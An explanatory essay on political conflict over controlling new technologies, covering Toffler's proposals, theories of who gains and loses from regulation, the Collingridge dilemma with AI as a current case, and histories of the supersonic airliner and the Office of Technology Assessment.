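# Political Conflict over the Control of Technology

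## Where does the expectation of bitter conflict come from?

Political conflict over the control of technology is the struggle over who may decide whether a society takes up a new technology, how fast, and on what terms. Control here means any public rule that delays, redirects, sets conditions on or forbids the development or use of a technology. Examples include a ban on a pesticide, a safety test that a drug must pass before sale, and a zoning vote that keeps an industrial plant out of a town. Governments have made such rules, and people have quarrelled over them, for centuries. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the largest current case.

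*Future Shock*, a 1970 bestseller by the American writer Alvin Toffler, is a well-known early statement of the idea that these conflicts would turn bitter as technology sped up. Toffler used "future shock" to mean the distress people feel when they face too much change in too short a time, a kind of culture shock in one's own society. He attributed it to technological acceleration, which he called the "accelerative thrust". He argued that innovations spread faster than they used to and that each one makes several more possible, so the process reinforces itself.

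### Toffler's case for control

Toffler made the argument for control in the book's nineteenth chapter, "Taming Technology". Population growth, the move to cities and shifts in the balance of young and old all speed up life, but he suspected that technology set these other changes in motion. Individuals could learn to pace themselves and schools could teach them to look ahead, but neither would slow the change itself. To prevent future shock on a mass scale, he argued, a society would have to regulate technological advance deliberately.

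He wanted technological progress to continue, because most of humanity was still poor and turning back would condemn billions to misery just as an escape came within reach. "We clearly need not less but more technology," he wrote, and he scorned people who dreamed of a return to nature. He objected to how technologies were selected. A poor country that is industrializing tends to take any machine that raises output, and may grow very fast by doing so. A rich country faces more inventions than it can absorb, and more powerful ones, so it has to choose among them.

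Toffler's examples of the choice were a supersonic airliner or artificial hearts, and cheap nuclear energy or research into the biochemistry of aggression. He also described OLIVER, a computer assistant that some researchers then hoped to build. It would learn its owner's values and take over increasingly important decisions for him. Societies that picked different combinations of these things would end up with different cultures. For Toffler, that made the choice political and too important to leave to engineers, businessmen or administrators.

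Toffler thought nobody was making the choice. One industrialist estimated that research spending in the United States and Europe would reach $73 billion a year by 1980, yet a team from the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development had looked for an American science policy and found none. "No one is in charge," Toffler concluded. His more important point was that every society already screens its inventions. Western firms drop those that will not make money, and communist planners dropped those that added nothing to growth or national power. If he is right, the dispute is over which test to use, and anyone defending the existing arrangement has to defend profit as the test.

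He tried to reassure scientists by placing control late in the process. He wrote that the issue was "not discovery but diffusion, not invention but application". Laboratories would stay free, and the public would have a say in what left them.

### The machinery

Toffler thought a society should ask four questions before it releases an innovation. The first is how it will affect the physical environment, including in distant places and in the future. His example of a delayed harm was the insecticide DDT. The second is how it will affect social and psychological life. The car, for example, changed cities and family ties, and cheap transistor radios were thought to have helped revive Arab nationalism. The third is how it will change people's values. The fourth concerns its "accelerative implications", meaning whether it will help society steer later advances or start many processes that nobody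 can steer.

He knew nobody could foresee every effect. Trials in limited areas or in communities of volunteers would reveal some of them, and modelling might reveal others. If serious damage looked likely, society had to be ready to block the technology.

The question about acceleration is hard to reconcile with the promise to leave discovery alone, because the innovations that most speed up later ones are often research tools, especially computers. An agency that held back such a tool for that reason would slow discovery too. Toffler also gave no measure of acceleration. He asked only that somebody weigh it, along with other disruptive effects, in a social version of cost-benefit accounting.

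Toffler proposed two institutions to apply the questions. One was a technology ombudsman, a public agency that would receive, investigate and act on complaints about irresponsible uses of technology. It could draw press attention to an offending company or government department, and it could sue for damages. Toffler's example was household detergent. Private firms had decided to launch it, and taxpayers and water users then bore the cost of the polluted water. He was open-minded about who should pay, so long as somebody was clearly responsible.

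While the ombudsman would act after harm had occurred, an "environmental screen" would act beforehand, and its lighter parts would require little from the state. Companies would employ staff to study the consequences of their own products. Some might have to test a product in a pilot area and publish a report before selling it more widely. Firms might also have to set money aside against possible harm, or pay premiums into a "technological insurance pool". Toffler preferred self-policing wherever it worked, and thought the less centralized the controls, the better.

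Toffler went on to propose giving the screen legal force. Panels of psychologists, economists and other social scientists would estimate how strongly an innovation would disrupt society, and when. For a few innovations with very large effects, an appraisal agency could seek restraining legislation or a court injunction to delay release until the public had fully debated it. Toffler would have stopped some projects altogether, on the principle that nobody should attempt an intervention in nature too big and sudden to monitor and correct. Egypt's Aswan Dam passed this test because any salt would build up in the soil slowly enough to catch. A plan to create an inland sea by flooding the interior of Brazil failed it, at least until adequate monitoring and emergency remedies existed.

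### The prediction

Toffler called his own proposals "fraught with explosive social consequences" and acknowledged that better ones might exist. He predicted that the politics of technology control would "trigger bitter conflict in the days to come", but said that society had to tame technology whether or not it caused conflict.

Toffler already saw that any talk of control raised fears of clumsy government interference and the objection that regulation would stifle initiative. He repeated the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's jibe that many liberals were happy for the state to manage the economy but favored laissez-faire for technology. He granted that overcontrol was a danger but thought a lack of control could be far worse.

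Toffler also saw a danger that a backlash against technology would go too far. An offshore drilling accident had fouled 800 square miles of the Pacific, Boeing was fighting public anger over its planned supersonic airliner, and scientists at several universities had stopped work for a "research moratorium" to discuss the social effects of their research. Toffler took these as the first signs of an international revolt that would shake parliaments for decades. The revolt might produce a responsible movement with positive goals for technology, but it might also lead people to look for scapegoats and, at its worst, become a "future-phobic fascism" that persecuted scientists. He thought it significant that striking students in Paris had written "death to the technocrats!" on a wall.

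The chapter lacks an account of who would fight whom. Toffler describes technophobes and nervous scientists, but no industries with profits to protect, workers with jobs at stake, regions or political parties. He gets a little closer in the next chapter, where he describes a "strange coalition of right wingers and New Leftists" united against long-range planning, and a growing quarrel in Washington between economists and social scientists over whether the government should publish statistics on social well-being. His observation about the coalition is shrewd, and later writers made much of similar coalitions.

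In *From future shock to social foresight*, written three decades after the book, Richard Slaughter criticizes Toffler for blaming rapid change on "technology" and overlooking the agencies and powers that decide what to develop and then market it. Slaughter argues that this made change seem like an outside force acting on bewildered individuals, who had no obvious place to resist it. He credits Toffler's proposals as one starting point for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995, but finds a gulf between "the power of the vision and the poverty of means".

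The criticism is mostly fair. Toffler identified profit and national power as the tests that inventions had to pass, and the detergent example shows that he understood how one party can gain while another is harmed. Yet he gave little weight to the radicals' charge that a ruling class steers society for its own benefit, because he thought the greater danger was that nobody steers it. If nobody does, reformers can take control without having to defeat an opponent. His forecast of bitter conflict is therefore hard to derive from the rest of the chapter, and it reads more like a sound political instinct than a conclusion.

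In *Futurology*, an early response in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Dick Pierce (1971) praised Toffler's account of accelerating change and agreed that it would leave no institution safe. Pierce was delighted that the draft, Social Security and the public schools might all collapse, and he thought libertarians should have voluntary replacements ready. He also thought little could be done to slow the change. Pierce and Toffler agreed about the facts of acceleration but wanted nearly opposite things from government, so better evidence about the pace of change would not have settled their disagreement.

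### Later versions

Writers around the turn of the century identified some of the opposing sides. Virginia Postrel, then the editor of *Reason*, argued in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998) that the main divide in American politics was now between people who welcome open-ended change and people who want a controlled or unchanging world, rather than between left and right. One of her examples comes from *Crossfire*, a television debate show that set left against right. Jeremy Rifkin, a left-leaning critic of biotechnology, and Pat Buchanan, a conservative commentator, were supposed to disagree. But when Buchanan said that many Americans were not equipped for the new kind of work and were losing their jobs, Rifkin was alarmed to find that he agreed.

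Stewart Brand (2000), in *Is Technology Moving Too Fast?*, came closer to naming the opposition. In the essay, written for *Time* and also published by the Long Now Foundation, he observed that older inventions such as the telephone and the car transformed society and then settled down, while the products of computers, biotechnology and nanotechnology help to make the next generation of the same technology. This is Toffler's accelerative thrust with a narrower, more testable mechanism. Brand wondered whether civilization needed a "NOT-SO-FAST button", but doubted that a free society could easily press one, since another country would take up whatever it gave up.

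Resistance might slow technology instead. Conservative religious groups could see radical new technologies as a moral threat, and political groups could see them as an economic or cultural one. Brand thought that single-issue voting blocs might form, like the anti-abortion movement, or that terrorists might appear like Theodore Kaczynski, the American who sent mail bombs in a campaign against industrial society. He also allowed for a less dramatic outcome, in which an ageing public tires of new technology and stops buying it. He guessed that technology would move more slowly than optimists expected and faster than pessimists thought people could bear.

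Reason's *Accelerating Change*, an essay on a 2002 book by the economic historian Joel Mokyr, restates this expectation most boldly, forecasting that the battle over technology will be the defining political conflict of the century. Unlike Toffler, it explains how the conflict would arise. In a market, people support a new product by buying it. Opponents can refuse to buy it but cannot stop their neighbours from doing so, so they turn to legislatures, which can block it for everyone. The essay's example is the European Union's effort to slow the introduction of genetically modified crops. It also predicts that technology's admirers will organize in response, whereas Toffler foresaw mainly a backlash.

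Ronald Bailey, a writer for the same magazine, used almost the same phrase about biotechnology. In a passage quoted by the bioethics site BioEdge, he predicted a "battle over life and death" against an alliance of left-wing and right-wing "bio-conservatives". His book review *Bioconservatives vs. Bioprogressives* (2012) also discusses this unlikely alliance. David Wood's *Four political futures* divides the coming debate into four camps: technosceptical, technoconservative, technolibertarian and technoprogressive. Wood expected these divisions to overshadow the one between left and right within 10 to 20 years.

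Several of these forecasters were advocates. Postrel and Bailey were defending technological change against its critics, and Wood was recruiting for the technoprogressives. People who care deeply about a cause tend to expect that others soon will too, so the forecasters' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of them also wrote about how important the conflict would become and which old enemies it would unite, whereas Toffler wrote about how bitter it would be, and an issue's importance doesn't determine how bitterly people fight over it.

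### Five marks of bitterness

Toffler never said what would count as bitter. To test his forecast, an observer needs signs that do not depend on guessing how angry anyone felt. Five marks of bitterness serve the purpose:

1. Money spent to defeat opponents. Lobbying over a clause in a bill is routine, but paying to end a legislator's career because of a vote on technology goes beyond it.
2. Close or party-line votes. Both halves matter, because an alliance of left and right of the kind Postrel described could split a legislature down the middle without following party lines.
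3. Attempts to strip a body of its power to decide. The losing side stops asking a legislature, agency or town for a different decision and tries to take the decision out of its hands.
4. Retaliation against individuals or firms, such as a dismissal or a cancelled contract that punishes someone for the position they took.
5. Threats or violence, whether against people or against property.

The marks apply equally to a company, a campaign group and a government, and they don't show which side is right. They also don't carry equal weight. A close vote is the weakest, because a legislature can split evenly without anger. Violence is the gravest, but a single person can commit it, so it is poor evidence of how widespread the anger is.

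## Why does controlling a technology divide people?

Toffler expected a bitter fight but did not name the parties to it. Joel Mokyr, the economic historian whose 2002 book prompted the *Reason* essay, had already worked out much of the answer. *The Political Economy of Technological Change* (Mokyr 1997) argued that almost any new technique leaves some people better off and others worse off. The *Reason* essay noted that a market gives the losers no way to vote "no", so they have a reason to want the decision made by someone who can block the technique.

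If a machine raises total income, its winners gain more than its losers lose, so in principle the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Mokyr thought this rarely happens directly, because somebody has to identify the losers and measure what they lost, people who expect compensation have less reason to adapt, and the winners have to agree on who pays. He counted welfare programs and farm subsidies as indirect compensation for groups that industrialization had hurt.

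Some losers have more reason to resist than others. Owners of obsolete machines seldom resist much, because they can buy the new ones. When steam engines threatened the value of water-mill sites in Lancashire, the mill owners bought steam engines. A craftsman can't buy new skills. His old ones took years to acquire, and though his children will adapt easily, he learns more slowly as he ages.

### Who gets to decide

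Every society needs some procedure that turns many people's opinions into one decision to adopt a technology or refuse it. Mokyr called this an aggregation rule and wrote it as

G = αG_M + βG_D + (1 − α − β)G_V

Each G on the right is the outcome in one arena, with 1 for "adopt" and 0 for "refuse". G_M is the market outcome. Firms adopt whatever is profitable, so people's preferences count in proportion to their money. G_D is the decision of an authorized body, such as a parliament, a court, a panel of experts or a dictator. Mokyr's list also includes a violent mob. G_V is the result of a popular vote, in which each person counts once. The market and the vote can easily produce different outcomes, for example when an innovation appeals to the rich and a poorer majority dislikes it.

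The weights α and β are the shares of the decision made by the market and by the authorized body, and the popular vote has the rest. Mokyr suggested reading these shares as the probabilities that a decision ends up in each arena. On that reading, G is the probability that society adopts the technology.

Suppose a new machine is profitable and the regulator would approve it, but most voters would reject it. Then G_M and G_D are 1 and G_V is 0. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the chance of adoption is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.8. Now suppose the opponents get more such decisions sent to referendums, so that α falls to 0.2 while β stays at 0.3. The chance of adoption drops to 0.5, although nobody has changed their mind about the machine. The opponents could also have lowered it to 0.5 under the original weights by persuading the regulator to refuse.

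*Innovation and Its Enemies* (Mokyr 1996), an earlier version of the paper, reduced all resistance to these two kinds of struggle, one over the decision rules and one within them. Winning the struggle over the rules is often worth more, because the new weights will also apply to the next machine. But the weights matter only when the arenas would produce different decisions. If voters also liked the machine, G would be 1 whatever the weights were, and people would have little reason to argue about procedure.

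The formula is crude because it treats the arenas as alternatives. A new drug needs a regulator's approval and then buyers, so a refusal in either arena stops it. The formula also uses one symbol for every authorized body, which hides contests between legislatures, such as preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

### When the innovators are the losers

Mokyr was explaining resistance to innovation, and Toffler predicted resistance to control. The same logic applies to both, because a rule that delays or forbids a technology also makes some people better off and others, including the innovators, worse off. The people the rule protects rarely compensate the innovators, for much the same reasons that innovators rarely compensate displaced workers. So the innovators look for an arena where they can go ahead. This is often the market, but it can also be a friendly agency or a court.

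Control also changes which owners have reason to fight. Mokyr's mill owners escaped their losses by investing in steam, but a firm whose main product the government bans may have no such alternative. Owners of capital who stay fairly quiet while technology advances can therefore be expected to object loudly when someone proposes to stop it.

### Five firms against 100 million people

People with a reason to fight do not always do so. The economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act together to further a shared interest unless somebody forces them to or offers them a separate reward for taking part. This contradicted the common assumption that a shared interest is enough.

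A rule might cost five firms $1 billion each and bring 100 million people $100 each. Its total benefit would be $10 billion, twice its total cost of $5 billion. But a single firm would gain by paying for an entire $100 million campaign against the rule if the campaign raised the chance of defeating it by more than ten percentage points.

The rule's supporters could match the campaign by giving $1 each, and each would gain $100 if the rule passed. But a supporter who gives $20 and improves the odds by one in a million gets an expected benefit of a hundredth of a cent. If the others win without her, she gets her $100 anyway. So she keeps her money, and so does everyone else, even if all 100 million want the rule. The firms have a milder form of the same problem, since each would like the other four to pay. Olson expected small groups to act, though less than would be best for them, with the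 largest member contributing more than its share.

Olson thought large organizations survive mainly by offering members something that outsiders can't get. His best example is the American Farm Bureau Federation, whose members got priority for technical help from government-paid advisers. It had 466,000 members in 1921. The government then restricted what the advisers could do for the bureau, and by 1933 membership had fallen to 163,000, even though the bureau was winning more for farmers in Congress than before. Low farm incomes could explain part of the fall, but the timing fits Olson's theory well.

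His theory implies limits on the power of business. A single industry wins tax breaks and lenient rules because it is often the only organized group that cares about them. Business as a whole has the same trouble organizing as any other large group. The National Association of Manufacturers spent as much as $5.5 million a year on politics, but American business still failed to stop the growth of social-welfare laws and progressive taxation. The five firms would do best when few voters are paying attention, a situation the political scientist Pepper Culpepper later called quiet politics.

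Olson's argument alone predicts silence more often than bitter conflict, because the 100 million people don't take part and the firms get their way in committee unopposed. A fight breaks out only if someone organizes the 100 million.

### Four kinds of regulatory politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulation by who benefits and who bears the costs. Costs and benefits can each be concentrated (large for a few people) or diffuse (small for each of very many), which gives four combinations. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of the 1980 book in which Wilson set out the scheme, lists his names for them. The examples here are simplified.

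| | Diffuse benefits | Concentrated benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Diffuse costs** | Majoritarian politics: a speed limit that slows all drivers and protects all of them | Client politics: a tax loophole for one industry |
| **Concentrated costs** | Entrepreneurial politics: the rule that costs five firms $1 billion each | Interest-group politics: a rule that favors one region's coal mines over another's |

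Entrepreneurial politics is named for the person who makes it possible, a politician or campaigner who sees an advantage in speaking for people who haven't organized. Much control of technology starts this way. Legislatures do pass such rules, although Olson's logic implies that they would almost never pass. When the entrepreneur builds a lasting organization, the issue moves into interest-group politics, where two organized sides can both raise money and punish politicians. Of the four combinations, interest-group politics is the most likely to produce the marks of bitterness.

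*Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on these four types, uses gun control to show how hard the entrepreneur's job can be. The National Rifle Association has a mass membership of gun owners and money from gun manufacturers, while the future victims of gun violence don't yet know they will be victims. About 80 percent of both Democrats and Republicans favored stronger background checks at gun shows, but Congress repeatedly voted down such checks.

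The future victims of any new technology have the same handicap, as do the people who would benefit from one that regulators hold back. DeLong reports that officials at the US Food and Drug Administration feared another thalidomide, the sedative that caused birth defects, more than the deaths of patients whom an unapproved drug might have saved. A child with birth defects can be identified, but nobody can say for certain which patients the missing drug would have cured. The bias can therefore lead to too little control or too much, depending on which group is easier to picture.

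Two objections to Wilson's scheme matter especially for new technologies. The legal scholar Peter Schuck, whom DeLong cites, asked what happens when nobody knows who will bear the costs and who will benefit, as is normal with a new technology. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* objects that politics itself helps determine who pays. Legislators can shift a cost from five firms to all taxpayers and so turn one kind of politics into another. The chapter therefore classifies disputes by which sides have organized, and it advises anyone who is losing to change which sides those are. Wilson's table is best used to describe a dispute at one moment, since both sides will be trying to move the dispute into a different category.

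### Firms that want control

The firms discussed so far have all opposed control, but many firms want it. In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a White House council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, and that industries sometimes feared he would get rid of costly rules. Yandle (1983) concluded in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that firms and unions want protection from competition and from technological change, and that a well-designed rule can provide both.

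Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" comes from American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they shut the legal competition for a day. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that lasting regulation needs both groups, because neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone. He also pointed out that bootleggers care about the details of a law. They would support a ban on Sunday sales but oppose a ban on Sunday drinking, even though Baptists might prefer the ban on drinking.

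One way to test a company that asks for control is to check whether the rule it wants would burden its rivals more than itself. Yandle's favorite case is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers on new coal-fired power plants even if they burned clean coal. Environmental groups mostly celebrated. Producers of dirty eastern coal did too, because the rule removed much of clean western coal's advantage.

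The theory is easy to overuse because almost any rule benefits someone, and benefiting from a rule doesn't prove that they worked for it. When courts and regulators closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers to protect the northern spotted owl, lumber prices rose. The timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had its own land, reported quarterly earnings up 81 percent. Yandle counts this as a success for bootleggers and Baptists, but his figures show only that the company benefited.

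An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses the same theory to make the opposite complaint, that freedom has almost no bootleggers on its side and must rely on Baptists. That may be true of freedom in general, whose benefits are diffuse, but not of the freedom to sell a particular product. The five firms in Olson's problem have $5 billion at stake in theirs and would welcome principled libertarians as allies. The libertarians' argument may still be right, just as the Baptists may have been right about alcohol.

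### Rulers who fear replacement

People in government have their own interests to protect. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) presents a model in which rulers block a new technology because it might remove them from power, even if it would make the country richer. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect. A loss of power is harder to settle than an economic loss, because a ruler who gives up power cannot make his successors keep a promise of compensation.

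In the model, rulers are most likely to block a technology when political competition is moderate, because they are then strong enough to stop it and insecure enough to want to. Rulers who face strong competition seldom block development, since they would lose office anyway if the economy stagnated. Securely entrenched rulers seldom block it either, because they have little to fear. Mokyr describes a possible case, the shoguns of Tokugawa Japan, who suppressed the making and use of muskets to keep their monopoly on violence. Whether this case fits the model depends on how secure the shoguns were.

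Conversely, people in power have a reason to resist limits on a technology that strengthens them, for example by making it easier to watch their opponents. So a government may restrict one technology and protect another from restriction, and in each case its wish to stay in power can explain the choice better than concern for the public's welfare does.

### The problem of timing

Who gains and who loses also depends on when the question of control comes up. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car, whose design and use would have been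 easy to alter in 1908, but nobody then could have predicted the air pollution it would cause.

According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, late control is difficult because groups with an interest in the technology have grown up around it. Before the five firms built their factories and had $1 billion each at stake, the same rule would have made them scrap some plans and write off a few engineers' salaries. Afterwards it threatens the factories, their workers and the customers who have arranged their lives around the product. Many of the people who would resist giving up the car, for example, are drivers.

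Rules become entrenched too. Yandle observed that a regulation usually results from a difficult political bargain, and the people who won it will defend it. An early rule that turns out to be a mistake may be as hard to remove as the technology would have been. Reasonable people can disagree over this before anyone has lost money. Some want to act on incomplete evidence because they fear being stuck with a bad technology, while others want to wait because they fear being stuck with a bad rule.

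Collingridge saw some hope of managing the dilemma. He favored controls that could adapt as evidence came in, which is close to Toffler's principle that nobody should attempt a change too big to monitor and correct. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, describes a newer approach, anticipatory governance, in which officials use trend analysis and scenarios to prepare for a technology before it arrives. Better foresight helps with the early half of the dilemma but much less with the late half, since a company will not give up its factory just because someone correctly predicted the problems.

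### What acceleration does to the dilemma

A technology that spreads faster can leave lawmakers too little time to act, even if its harms also come to light sooner, because passing a law takes just as long. In a hypothetical case, the harms of a technology become clear six years after its launch, the interests around it become immovable after twelve, and a law takes four years to pass. Lawmakers who start work when the harms are clear will finish in year ten, with two years to spare. If the technology spreads twice as fast, the harms are clear after three years and the interests are immovable after six, but the law passes in year seven, a year too late.

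The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Some existing rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer, so these rules may miss some of the systems they were meant to catch. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) notes that generative AI has spread faster than personal computers or the commercial internet did, and concludes that such systems are now more likely to become entrenched before anyone has examined them properly.

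People may also have more to gain or lose when technology changes quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which considers what would happen if AI progress began to sustain itself, suggests that faster change raises the costs of adjustment. It also suggests that rapid change could give political elites a brief surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions. Both claims are conjectures, though the first fits the example of Mokyr's craftsman, who might have retired before a slow change reached him.

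Rapid change can also weaken old interests. Microwave links, computers and satellites overtook the wires on which AT&T had built its telephone monopoly, and Yandle credits them with helping to undo the regulations that protected it. A new generation of a technology gives lawmakers another chance to set terms before anyone has invested much in it, though they lose some of that advantage if the same companies own every generation.

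Acceleration thus strengthens the arguments on both sides. Supporters of control can say that waiting has become more dangerous, and opponents can say that rules go out of date almost as soon as they are written. Toffler did not make this argument, but it is the closest one can come to deriving his forecast from acceleration itself.

### What self-interest explains badly

Most of these theories assume that people know what they want and that it is mainly money or power. They fit many disputes, but people also divide when their interests are the same. Mokyr noted that two people with equal dislike of risk may disagree about how likely a new technique is to fail, because it has no track record. Experts often disagree too, which tends to increase public protest. People also judge a technology by who is associated with it. Quinine, the first really effective drug against malaria, reached England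 with a reputation as a Jesuit medicine. Oliver Cromwell, who suffered from malarial fever, refused to take it, and Mokyr thinks such prejudice delayed its full acceptance by half a century.

Moral movements are a harder problem for Olson, who wrote that his theory was "not at all sufficient" for philanthropic and religious lobbies, and that people who work for lost causes run counter to it. He could have rescued the theory by counting a clear conscience as one more private benefit, but he saw that no evidence could then refute it. He dismissed these movements too easily, thinking that groups devoted to lost causes were insignificant and that mass movements were "usually not very massive". Yet one of his own examples, the Anti-Saloon League, was a church-backed campaign that helped bring about national Prohibition, one of the most drastic controls ever imposed on an industry.

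Olson suggested one way in which large groups might act rationally without special rewards. If people expect a boundless benefit, such as a utopia, then even a tiny chance of helping to bring it about could be worth a significant sacrifice. He doubted that this was the best way to understand utopian movements, but the argument fits technologies that some people expect to abolish disease and others expect to end human life. Some people will give up their careers for a one-in-a-million chance of helping humanity survive, even though the same chance of gaining $100 is worth almost nothing.

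Conviction also makes a dispute harder to settle. A weaver who loses his livelihood would accept a large enough payment, but someone who believes a technology is wicked will regard the offer as a bribe. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* adds that "bootleggers", who support a regulation for profit, can set anger aside, whereas "Baptists", who support it on moral grounds, often act on anger, and voters do so most of all. Financial interests may keep a conflict going for years, but much of the bitterness probably comes from people with no financial stake in it.

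Finally, many people who are called enemies of technology by their opponents want a different technology. Mokyr calls the existing technique T0 and the one the market would choose T1. Some resisters prefer a third option, T2. He cites Amory Lovins, an advocate of "soft" energy technologies, as someone who wanted to redirect technical change rather than stop it. The aggregation rule can't represent a preference for T2, because it allows only "adopt" and "refuse".

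A third option can make compromise easier, since conditions on a technology may satisfy people who would otherwise vote to ban it. A third option can also make the voting procedure matter more. Suppose a third of voters rank the options T1, T2, T0, another third rank them T2, T0, T1, and the rest rank them T0, T1, T2. Majorities then prefer T1 to T2, T2 to T0, and T0 to T1. If the voters compare two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner.

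## How bitter were the fights over earlier technologies?

Conflicting interests explain why people fight over a technology, but not how hard they fight. Six earlier disputes offer some evidence on that. Five were over the supersonic airliner, recombinant DNA, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and CFC gases. The sixth was over the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that Congress set up to study technologies in general and the nearest American equivalent of what Toffler proposed. The questions for each are who wanted control, who resisted and why, which of the five marks of bitterness appeared, and what rule resulted.

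### The supersonic airliner

President Kennedy committed the US government to pay for a supersonic transport, or SST, in 1963, largely because Britain and France were building the Concorde. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of the book *Advice and Dissent*, describes how the design became heavier and louder than promised. Kennedy's proposal called for a 350,000-pound plane whose sonic boom, the shock wave that trails any aircraft flying faster than sound, would stay below 1.5 pounds per square foot at cruising speed. Boeing's final design weighed 750,000 pounds, and its boom was expected to reach 2 pounds per square foot in cruise and 3.5 during acceleration. Kennedy's proposal had compared a boom of 2.5 pounds to thunder or an explosion at close range.

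The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the supersonic airliner project, had already tested sonic booms on the public. In 1964 it subjected Oklahoma City to eight a day for five months, at an average pressure of 1.3 pounds per square foot. Afterwards, 73 percent of the residents polled thought they could learn to tolerate the booms. Almost 5,000 people filed claims for damage such as broken glass and plaster.

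The campaign against the plane began with William Shurcliff, a physicist who helped run a particle accelerator at Harvard and MIT. In 1967 he and a Harvard biologist founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. He ran it from home in the evenings and addressed newsletters to its 4,000 members with a machine he had built from wood, rubber bands and a bicycle handlebar grip. He fits Wilson's description of a policy entrepreneur, since each person under the flight path had only a little peace and quiet at stake. By 1970 environmental groups had formed a larger coalition. On the first Earth Day, according to Kurlander, police at Boston's airport arrested twelve protesters who had climbed into coffins.

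The aerospace industry, much of organized labor and the White House defended the American supersonic transport against its critics. Jobs were a serious concern. *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999) reports that aerospace employment fell from more than 1.4 million in 1967 to 900,000 in mid-1971. National prestige also mattered to President Nixon, who wanted the country to lead the world in air transport. He ordered two reviews of the project in 1969. Both were unfavorable, and one panel told him to end the government's support, but he kept the reviews confidential and went ahead. Senator Barry Goldwater accused the plane's critics of using the "big lie" technique of Nazi propaganda.

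Late in 1970 the Senate voted 52–41 to end funding for the supersonic transport. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023), negotiators from the two chambers restored the money, the Senate rejected their compromise, and Congress kept the project alive for three months with a stopgap law. Most of the later votes, recorded in Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls, were just as close. On March 18, 1971, the House voted 217–204 to remove the money and confirmed the decision the same day by 215–204. Six days later the Senate voted 51–46 against restoring it. The House voted 201–195 on May 12 to revive the funding, but within a week the Senate removed the $85.3 million by 58–37.

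These votes were close but did not follow party lines. Time's *How the SST Died* reported that 17 Republican senators, more than a third of the party's senators, and almost half of the House Republicans voted against Nixon in March. Nixon had lobbied hard. He wrote to Senator Margaret Chase Smith of Maine that he was pleased to cancel the closure of a naval shipyard on her state's border. She showed the letter to reporters and voted against the plane.

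According to Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, Nixon was angry that some of his science advisers had opposed the supersonic transport (SST) and a missile-defense system before Congress, and he retaliated by abolishing their committee in January 1973.

The SST's opponents had an unusual advantage, because they only had to stop the government from paying for it. A research institute whose market estimates Kennedy used had found "no economic justification" for the program, and no company was going to fund the plane itself. In Mokyr's terms, the market would have rejected the SST, and only the authorized body, the government, had kept it going. Banning a profitable airliner would have been much harder. The FAA did later prohibit commercial jets from making sonic booms over land, but by then no American manufacturer had a supersonic airliner that the rule would affect.

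### The Office of Technology Assessment

The SST fight helped persuade Congress that it needed technical advice of its own. Representative Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat, had been promoting "technology assessment" since the mid-1960s. Much like Toffler, he wanted a body that would warn Congress early about the side effects of new technologies.

Opponents of technology assessment called it "technology arrestment" and "technology harassment". Larry Ruff, an economist, told Daddario's subcommittee that no committee could work out all the effects of a technology, even one from the past, and that Congress would do better to charge polluters a fee. Daddario replied that he did not intend to regulate every gadget. He and his allies began to talk less about controlling technology and more about challenging the president's experts. The House passed the bill in 1972 by 256–118. Democrats supported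 it 180–39, while Republicans narrowly opposed it, 79–76.

By then Congress had taken out most of what Toffler would have wanted. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could not take anyone to court, unlike the appraisal agency and ombudsman he had proposed. It had no power to regulate and did not recommend policies. It answered to a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and mostly studied what committee chairmen asked it to study. According to Kunkle, the board bypassed the office's council of outside experts when it chose the first project. The council's chairman resigned in 1975. A director who drew up his own list of long-range topics held the job for less than a year and a half.

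OTA had no power to control a technology, but it did well as an advisory body and gave Congress good grounds for exercising control. It produced about 750 publications in two decades. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, a 2004 history of the office, credits a report on Social Security's computers with helping to save several hundred million dollars. After another report found no scientific basis for using lie detectors to screen personnel, Congress passed a law in 1988 that strictly limited their use by employers.

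In 1994 Republicans won both chambers of Congress on a promise to cut spending, including Congress's own budget. The next year they ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1 percent of that budget.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) reports that Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill, praised the office's professionals but argued that other agencies could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye answered that those agencies employed auditors, budget analysts and overworked researchers, and that none could replace a staff of technical experts. Inouye had the stronger argument, since Congress later paid one of those agencies, the Government Accountability Office, to build up a technology-assessment staff almost from scratch.

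Critics also said OTA was too slow, and they had a point. A typical report took 18 to 24 months, and some arrived after Congress had voted. Former staff members replied that they worked on "termites in the basement problems" rather than "wolf at the door problems". That describes most of their subjects fairly, but it did not help legislators who had to vote soon.

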